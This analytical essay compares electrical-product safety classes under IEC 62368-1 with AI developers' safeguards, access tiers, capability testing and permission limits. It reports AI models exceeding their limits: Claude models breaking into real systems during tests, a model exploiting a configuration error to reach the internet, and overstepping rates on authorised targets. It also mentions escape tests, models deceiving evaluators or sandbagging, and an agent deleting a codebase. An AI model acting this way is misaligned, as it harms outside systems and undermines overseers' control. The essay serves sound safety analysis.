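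The tests in IEC 62368-1 can stay the same for years because they are designed for cases where nobody deliberately creates the conditions for an injury. For example, a laboratory only has to push a probe against a cover with a force of 30 newtons. AI developers have to assume that people will try to defeat their safeguards and will learn from each attempt, which is why Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that its protections will always be sufficient.

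Developers test their safeguards mainly by paying people to attack them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as the hundreds of participants in the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. The company built an automated system, compared it with bounties run on its biological-weapons filters between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met in October. The result is useful evidence about the testing method, but it does not show that the filters would stop a well-funded state.

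Outside testing is growing as well. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report has significant redactions and covers a model past the automated-research threshold. Test labs for electrical products have a simpler job than AI assessors because they can apply published pass criteria.

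### Assuming the higher level without proof

A manufacturer may declare an electrical source to be in a higher class without proving that it belongs there. Anthropic did something similar on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model had crossed the biological-weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one of its trials, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model's help as without it, which Anthropic judged too close to its level of concern.

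The decision was sound by the logic of IEC 62368-1. If the model was less dangerous than feared, the main drawbacks were security that was stronger than necessary and filters that might block some legitimate biology questions. If the company had instead underestimated the danger, people could have used a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

OpenAI has applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity. Coulton's short Bloomberg item *OpenAI* (2025) reported that the company had decided to assume that new models could pose a High risk. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra. By 1 September it had enough evidence to confirm that level, so the precaution had given it 25 days to act before the evidence was complete. According to OpenAI's *Path to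 Astra*, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The method works less well at the highest capability levels. Declaring an electrical source class 3 is useful because the standard already specifies suitable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Instead of declaring the higher level, it published a report on whether the model might sabotage its work, a step similar to one that crossing the threshold would have required. This partial precaution was perhaps reasonable, since declaring a higher level helps only if the developer knows which safeguards would be enough.

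### Access that depends on the user

The electrical standard requires less protection for a trained engineer than for an ordinary person. AI developers have started to vary access in a similar way. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections let some trusted users bypass its filters. Under its 2024 plan, the company would vet applicants for trustworthiness and the benefit of their work. For example, a vaccine researcher might need answers that the filters normally block.

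*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes turning this practice into a general three-tier system. The table roughly pairs the tiers with the standard's three kinds of person.

| Electrical standard | Proposed tier | Conditions of access |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | AI for Learning | Open to all, including anonymous users, with deliberately limited capability |
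| Instructed person | AI for Exploration | Registration, identity checks and records of use, stricter as capability rises |
| Skilled person | Full-Scale Frontier AI | Vetted organisations only, with full logging and access that the provider can revoke |

Toh and Jain would assign each system to a tier based on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The system goes in the highest tier that any of these four factors indicates. This is stricter than the electric shock rule, under which a source must exceed both the voltage and current limits to leave its class. They suggest an autonomy scale from 0 to 4, where a system at 0 only answers prompts and one at 4 can acquire resources or modify its own deployment. A system at level 3 or 4 moves towards the top tier even if it is otherwise unremarkable.

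The proposal has its own version of classification by declaration, in which a system not yet shown to be safe may go into the next higher tier until the developer supplies the evidence. A developer cannot lower a powerful system's tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to make these decisions.

The frameworks would not allow anyone to download a top-tier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A user who has the weights can remove the safeguards, and researchers have stripped the safety training from one large open model for less than $200 of computing. A provider that keeps the model on servers it controls can monitor its use and cut off access.

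The comparison with skilled persons breaks down because an electrical engineer's skill mainly protects the engineer, who has every reason to avoid a shock. A trained virologist with an unrestricted model could harm other people, and skill would make an ill-intentioned one more dangerous. AI access schemes therefore have to judge intentions, which are harder to certify than training. Logging helps by making users accountable, but it may identify the culprit only after the harm has occurred.

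The tiers are also much less precise than the electrical classes. Toh and Jain suggest using training compute and tests of dangerous capabilities to set the boundaries, but they let the bodies that would run the system decide what evidence each tier requires.

### OpenAI's staged review and safety cases

OpenAI recently extended its safeguards to the period before a model's release. In July 2026, an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain OpenAI's most capable models. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes safeguards for research, employee use and release to outside users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

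During research, the company trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to escape. Before employees can use a model more widely, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, it runs further tests and studies the alerts from internal use. IEC 62368-1 has no equivalent of the first two stages because it covers finished products, not their development in the laboratory.

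One of the new safeguards, a system called Control Room, works much like an interlock. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though that may be a long time for a model that works much faster than a person. If Control Room becomes unavailable, output from the most capable research models also stops, just as a printer's motor should stay off if its cover switch breaks. But this is functional safety, which IEC 62368-1 largely leaves out.

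The reviews led OpenAI to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company also delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they did not yet meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes.

OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

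Anthropic's reports already take a similar form. The company's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, on eight main claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. This format makes it easier for critics to find the weak step in the argument, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough for "unlikely". The electrical standard's committee has already made most of those decisions before an engineer takes any measurements.

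## Whether an AI capability can be graded like an energy source

An AI system could be put in class 1, 2 or 3 according to the harm it could do without safeguards, and the class would then determine which safeguards it needs. This would follow the electrical standard more closely than the developers' policies do. Nobody appears to have published such a scheme, so the comparison with energy classes is an analogy rather than an existing method.

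The closest proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), which is modeled on the American drug classes and Anthropic's safety levels. It counts how many of autonomy, generality and intelligence a system has to a high degree.

| Tier | AI system | Main requirement before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | None |
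| 1 | Strong in one | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | An approved assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Formal (mathematical) verification that the system meets its specification |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit |

The tiers are based on a count because the qualities are most dangerous together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that an AI needs three properties at once, including intelligence and goals of its own, to pose the dangers the paper describes. This resembles the rule that an electrical source must exceed both its voltage and current limits to leave a class. But the tiers describe the system rather than what reaches a person. For example, a simple trading bot that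 is strong only in autonomy would share tier 1 with AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, even though only the bot can lose people's money.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) also starts with the source of harm. It sorts hazards by aspects of the AI, such as situational awareness or control of physical equipment. This produces a checklist for finding hazards but doesn't set limits.

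For energy-style classes to work, AI would have to meet four conditions that electricity meets fairly well:

1. **Measurement.** A tester can find the most that the source can deliver.
2. **Threshold.** The limits refer to something whose tolerance stays roughly the same.
3. **Combination.** An engineer can work out the class of several sources together.
4. **Passivity.** The source does not respond to the safeguards around it.

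### Measuring the most a model can do

A tester can find a power supply's maximum output by varying the load, or calculate it if the source is simple. No known formula gives an AI model's maximum capability, and its test score depends heavily on how the tester elicits that capability.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, shows how large the effect can be. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level by comparing the number of actions the AI takes with a human baseline. The games are not dangerous, but a test of hacking or biology would have the same measurement problem.

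OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the test's standard setup, according to the organiser's figure quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ARC Prize's *Results* gives it a score of 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With a class limit at 80%, the same model would fall into two different classes depending on the setup.

Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, shows more of the pattern, because ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

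| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations to fit in its memory. On the standard setup, the model scored twice as high with reasoning effort set to "none" as with it set to "low", so a tester who tried only those two settings might conclude that reasoning makes the model worse.

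OpenAI had found the same weakness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize now publishes results for both setups.

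A test to find the most a model can do needs different rules from a test to compare models fairly. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use but rules out setups custom-made for the test. That is reasonable for ranking models, but a hazard test would have to include custom setups too, because someone who wants a model to attack a power station can build whatever software helps. In one of ARC Prize's experiments, GPT-6 Astra could run code, and it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict the movements of patrolling guards.

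*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford meeting of experts, treats capability tests as lower bounds. A score shows that a model can do at least this much, whereas the electrical classes depend on an upper bound.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends leaving a margin large enough to cover the uncertainty. The size of that margin is hard to choose, because better settings raised models' scores by different factors: 1.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.6 for GPT-6 Astra at low effort. The two Astra factors may be too low, because those models' scores had little or no room left to rise.

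A committee could standardise the search for a model's highest capability, much as the electrical standard does for energy sources. It could fix the tools, the levels of effort and the budget, and grade the model on its highest score. Two laboratories would then be more likely to assign the same class, though a cleverer user might still get more out of the model.

The class would also apply only to the tested version. Toh and Jain point out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model, merge it with another or connect it to new tools, and no one has to test the result.

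### What an AI limit could refer to

The electrical limits are based on human physiology, which barely changes. When the committee halved an older limit for electric shock, it had better evidence of how sensitive people are to shock, but that sensitivity had not increased.

AI capability thresholds have no such anchor. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind defines them by how much a model would add to someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. It expects the thresholds to change as society adapts. For example, a model that can exploit a flaw in hospital software can do less harm once hospitals install the update that removes the flaw, even though the model's ability hasn't changed.

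An AI limit could refer to several kinds of recipient:

| Recipient | Possible limit | How long the limit would last |
|---|---|---|
| A human body | The force of a robot arm | Indefinitely |
| A bank account | Euros spent per day | Until the owner's finances change |
| A particular version of a program | Ability to break into it | Until the next update |
| Society as a whole | Added chance of a catastrophe | Until attackers, defences or other AI models change |

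Grading works for the first row because that row describes ordinary product safety. The developers' policies are mostly about the last row, where the model's harm comes through other people and institutions.

The best reply is to fix the level of acceptable harm and let the capability threshold move. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) show in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that other industries fix the level of acceptable harm. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies set similar limits and use them to help choose capability thresholds, which are easier to test.

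An imaginary example shows why the capability threshold would keep moving. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may raise the yearly chance of a certain cyberattack by no more than 1 in 1,000:

| Groups that try each year | Most the model may add to each group's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

If the model becomes free and a hundred times as many groups try, the threshold has to be a hundred times as strict, although the model has not changed. The regulator would also need to know how many groups there are, whereas an engineer can measure a hot surface without knowing how many people will touch it.

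People also agree less about what counts as harm. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" in AI has stretched beyond its meaning in safety science to include milder harms and new kinds of harm. Raman and colleagues, for instance, use a definition of intolerable risk that covers inequality and unwelcome changes in social norms as well as severe harm to the public. These broader harms may matter a great deal, but no experiment like Dalziel's could find the level at which they begin. A class scheme would probably have to leave them out and cover a few physical or financial harms, much as the electrical standard covers pain, injury and fire.

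### Whether low-class parts stay low-class together

Electrical sources can also change class when combined. Two 48-volt d.c. supplies are each ES1, but connected in series they give 96 volts, which is ES2 if they can also deliver more than 2 mA. A third brings the total to 144 volts, which can be ES3. Leakage currents from several products can add up similarly. The analogy therefore requires that someone be able to calculate the class of a combination of AI systems, even if that class is higher than 1.

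For simple repetition, this is possible. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, come closest to an energy measure for AI. They define an agent's "decision-energy density" as

decisions per unit of time × average impact × number of places each decision takes effect

and add up the results for all the agents in an organisation. If an agent makes 10 pricing decisions an hour, each one affects 100 shops, and an average decision puts €2 at stake in each shop, the product is €2,000 an hour. The formula works here because the impact has a unit. Shu and Wei do not supply one for decisions in general, and they do not divide the scale into classes.

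They also show how small risks accumulate. If each of N actions has an independent chance p of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such event is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss, and a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day. The chance of at least one loss is then about 10% on any one day and 95% over 30 days, yet someone grading each action separately would put them all in the lowest class. These figures assume that failures are independent, which is doubtful because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Failures may therefore be less frequent but come many at a time.

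Adding grades fails when the parts do different things. One agent might be able to read a company's private files but not send anything outside, while another can send email but not open the files. Neither could leak a customer list alone, but together they could if they can exchange messages. Adding their separate grades would miss this risk because each agent scores zero for leaks.

Raman and colleagues recommend testing how capabilities interact and how models interact, and they mention combining large models with small specialised tools. The amount of testing grows quickly with the number of tools, since twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

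A more practical reply is to grade the assembled system by what can flow through it. An organisation could assign a high class to any system that can both read private data and send messages outside, even if its parts are harmless alone and whatever they were built for. IEC 62368-1 treats two contacts that a person can touch at once in a similar way. Grading by flow works for leaks because the route is easy to describe, but it helps less when a combination of parts produces a new skill, such as when a chemistry model and a planning model can together design something neither could alone.

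### Whether the source reacts to its safeguards

A capable AI model may respond to its safeguards, either because someone has told it to get past them or because they stand between it and its task. It might look for a weak spot, remember where it was or wait until testing is over. Electric current does none of these things, although a high enough voltage will break through insulation and heat can crack it.

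A test from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes stated limits from enforced ones. The agent reads a text that asks for a change in an app the user has not authorised it to modify. Nothing blocks the change, so an attempt usually succeeds, but any attempt counts as a failure, even if the app refuses it. In the electrical standard's terms, the missing authorisation is like a warning label, and software that rejects the change would be like insulation.

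Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which an enforced limit disappeared and Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

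Part of this fits the electrical model well. One error removed the barrier in front of something dangerous. For a class 3 source, the standard would have required a second barrier that did not depend on the same configuration. The models also seem to have passed through an existing gap, as current does when there is a gap in insulation, rather than attacking the barrier.

The comparison with an energy source fits what happened next less well. Current that escapes through a gap can hurt only someone who completes the circuit, but the models went on to break into systems that had their own defences. How far the harm spread depended on the models' skill and on how they interpreted the task, and a power supply has no counterpart to either.

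A model's tendency to overstep its limits is also separate from its ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model, did so in none. A grade based on ability alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for this behaviour.

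The improvement is welcome, but how much a result of zero shows depends on the number of cases. Even 300 cases without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 1%, or 100 failures in 10,000 similar tasks. Good behaviour also may not carry over to the next version. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found mission creep common in GPT-6.2 Astra and called the model "pretty misaligned".

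Unlike a power supply, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which can spoil the measurement. Raman and colleagues devote one of their three case studies to models that deceive their evaluators. If a model deliberately underperforms, testers may not find its maximum capability however many settings they try.

The best reply is to use safeguards that work however the model behaves. A computer with no network connection stays disconnected no matter how persuasive its software's output is. But most useful AI systems need some connection, and the safeguard is then usually more software. The reliability of that software is a matter of functional safety, which IEC 62368-1 mostly excludes.

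### Training compute

AI classes could be based on the computation used to train a model, its test scores or the permissions it has in use.

Training compute is the easiest to measure. It is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A common estimate is six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of word fragments in its training text. For 100 billion values and 15 trillion fragments, this gives 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer can calculate this estimate before training starts.

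The result is just under the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models above the threshold have stricter duties. A US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the government rescinded the order in January 2025.

Training compute can be measured repeatably, but it describes how a model was made rather than what it can do. It is more like the energy a factory used to build a battery than the power the battery can deliver. A battery that took more energy to make is often more powerful, but engineers don't choose its insulation based on that energy.

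Toh and Jain note that the link between compute and capability also shifts as training methods become more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match today's 10²⁵-operation model in three years with about 4 × 10²³ operations, far below the legal threshold. The training compute figure also stays the same whether the developer runs one copy of the model or a million, and whether it gives those copies access to a calculator or a bank account.

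Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve closer study. The mass limits in IEC 62368-1 for equipment that might tip over serve a similar purpose. As an initial filter, the EU's compute threshold is useful, and its crudeness matters less.

### Test scores

Test scores are closer than compute to what matters, and Koessler and colleagues prefer them as the main trigger for extra safeguards. Besides the trouble with elicitation, test scores have a maximum, so they cannot measure increases in capability beyond it.

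ARC Prize's results table lists a score of 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, dated 9 July 2026, and 99.95% for GPT-6, dated 2 September. Part of the rise came from the adapted setup, but GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard one. If a committee had started class 2 at 20% and class 3 at 50%, OpenAI's models would have gone straight from class 1 to class 3 in under eight weeks.

The test can hardly distinguish one model from a better one once scores pass 99%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so this is also happening with tests of skills that can do harm. A voltmeter with its needle at the end of the scale still shows that the voltage is high, but an engineer could not use the reading to choose insulation. Testers can write harder tests, as ARC Prize has done twice, but limits set on the old tests do not carry over to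 the new ones.

Test scores would also need to be linked to harm. Caputo and colleagues suggest defining tiers by the likelihood and severity of harm where the evidence allows. They think cybersecurity is the most promising area because attacks are common and organisations already report them. Minor AI-assisted attacks will probably come before major ones and provide data for the estimates. These data could eventually link test scores to harm, somewhat as let-go experiments linked milliamperes to effects on the body. No such data exist for rare catastrophes, so the memo uses scenarios instead.

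### Permissions

The remaining option is to grade what an agent is allowed and able to do in a particular setting. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) proposes governing agents by the actions they can take on their own, such as running code, searching the internet or modifying documents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates several properties on three levels. For example, an agent's "blast radius" may be a single user, a department, or the whole organisation and the public. The framework also rates the sensitivity of the data the agent uses and whether it controls other agents.

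With this scale, the designer sets the maximum instead of trying to discover it, much as an engineer does by adding a current limiter. The scale also makes a version of inherently safe design possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists limits on an agent's ability to influence the world among the ways to avoid hazardous capabilities.

#### An illustration: a limit of 20 euros a day

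Suppose a company's AI agents order office supplies. The payment provider refuses any purchase that would take an agent's spending for the day above €20, and the agents cannot change that limit. The company decides that it would hardly notice a loss of up to €100 a day (class 1), a loss of up to €5,000 a day would hurt but do no lasting damage (class 2), and a larger daily loss could endanger the business (class 3).

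| Arrangement | Most the agents can spend in a day | Class |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | €20 | 1 |
| 100 copies, each with its own limit | €2,000 | 2 |
| 100 copies that also share a total limit of €100 | €100 | 1 |
| 100 copies with no working limit and €50,000 in the account | €50,000 | 3 |

These figures do not depend on how intelligent the agents are or how well anyone has tested them, and they combine by simple multiplication. The recipient is also fixed, but only for this company. A loss of €2,000 a day would ruin many households and go unnoticed at a large bank, whereas the current that stops a person letting go of a wire varies much less between people.

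Under the electrical standard's method, the class would also depend on the worst single fault. If one program enforces all the limits and can fail in a way that lets every payment through, the agents are class 3 even while the program works. The company could fix this by giving the agents a prepaid account that holds €5,000 and has no overdraft. If the program then failed, the company would lose at most €5,000, so the agents would be class 2.

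If the allowance resets at midnight, the 100 copies could spend €4,000 within a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. A limit on spending over any 24-hour period would prevent this. If an agent can create more copies, each with its own allowance, total spending has no ceiling unless all the copies share an overall limit. Shu and Wei would require outside approval before AI agents could significantly expand their own authority, and would ban them from making irreversible decisions or directly controlling critical resources.

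The limit covers some harms and misses others:

| What the agents might do | Whether the limit bounds the harm |
|---|---|
| Order things nobody needs | Yes, to €2,000 a day |
| Pay a fraudster who has tricked them | Yes, to the same amount |
| Sign 24-month contracts at €20 a month | Only the first payments; 100 contracts signed in one day commit the company to €48,000 |
| Email customer records to a stranger | No, because it costs nothing |
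| Delete the company's files | No |
| Buy something cheap but dangerous | No, because the price is no guide to the harm |

The last three rows are plausible. The Singapore Consensus mentions an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. A spending limit would not have prevented this. Similarly, a coin cell's voltage can be measured accurately, but it is the wrong measure of the danger to a child who swallows the cell.

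The company could set a separate limit for each kind of harm, much as a single electrical connection has one class for shock and another for fire. It could cap the number of files an agent may delete in a day and keep backups that the agent cannot reach. This works for harms that grow with something countable. Information leaks are harder to limit this way, because one email containing a password may do more damage than a thousand others. Removing the agent's permission to send email is safer but makes the agent less useful.

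Test scores still matter when permissions are in place, because the payment provider's limit is itself software. The limit will block a weak model's excess purchases, but a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems might get around it, and a persuasive one might talk an employee into raising it. The company therefore needs to know roughly how capable its agents are to decide how strong the enforcement must be, just as the designer of a class 3 circuit needs to know roughly how high its voltage can go.
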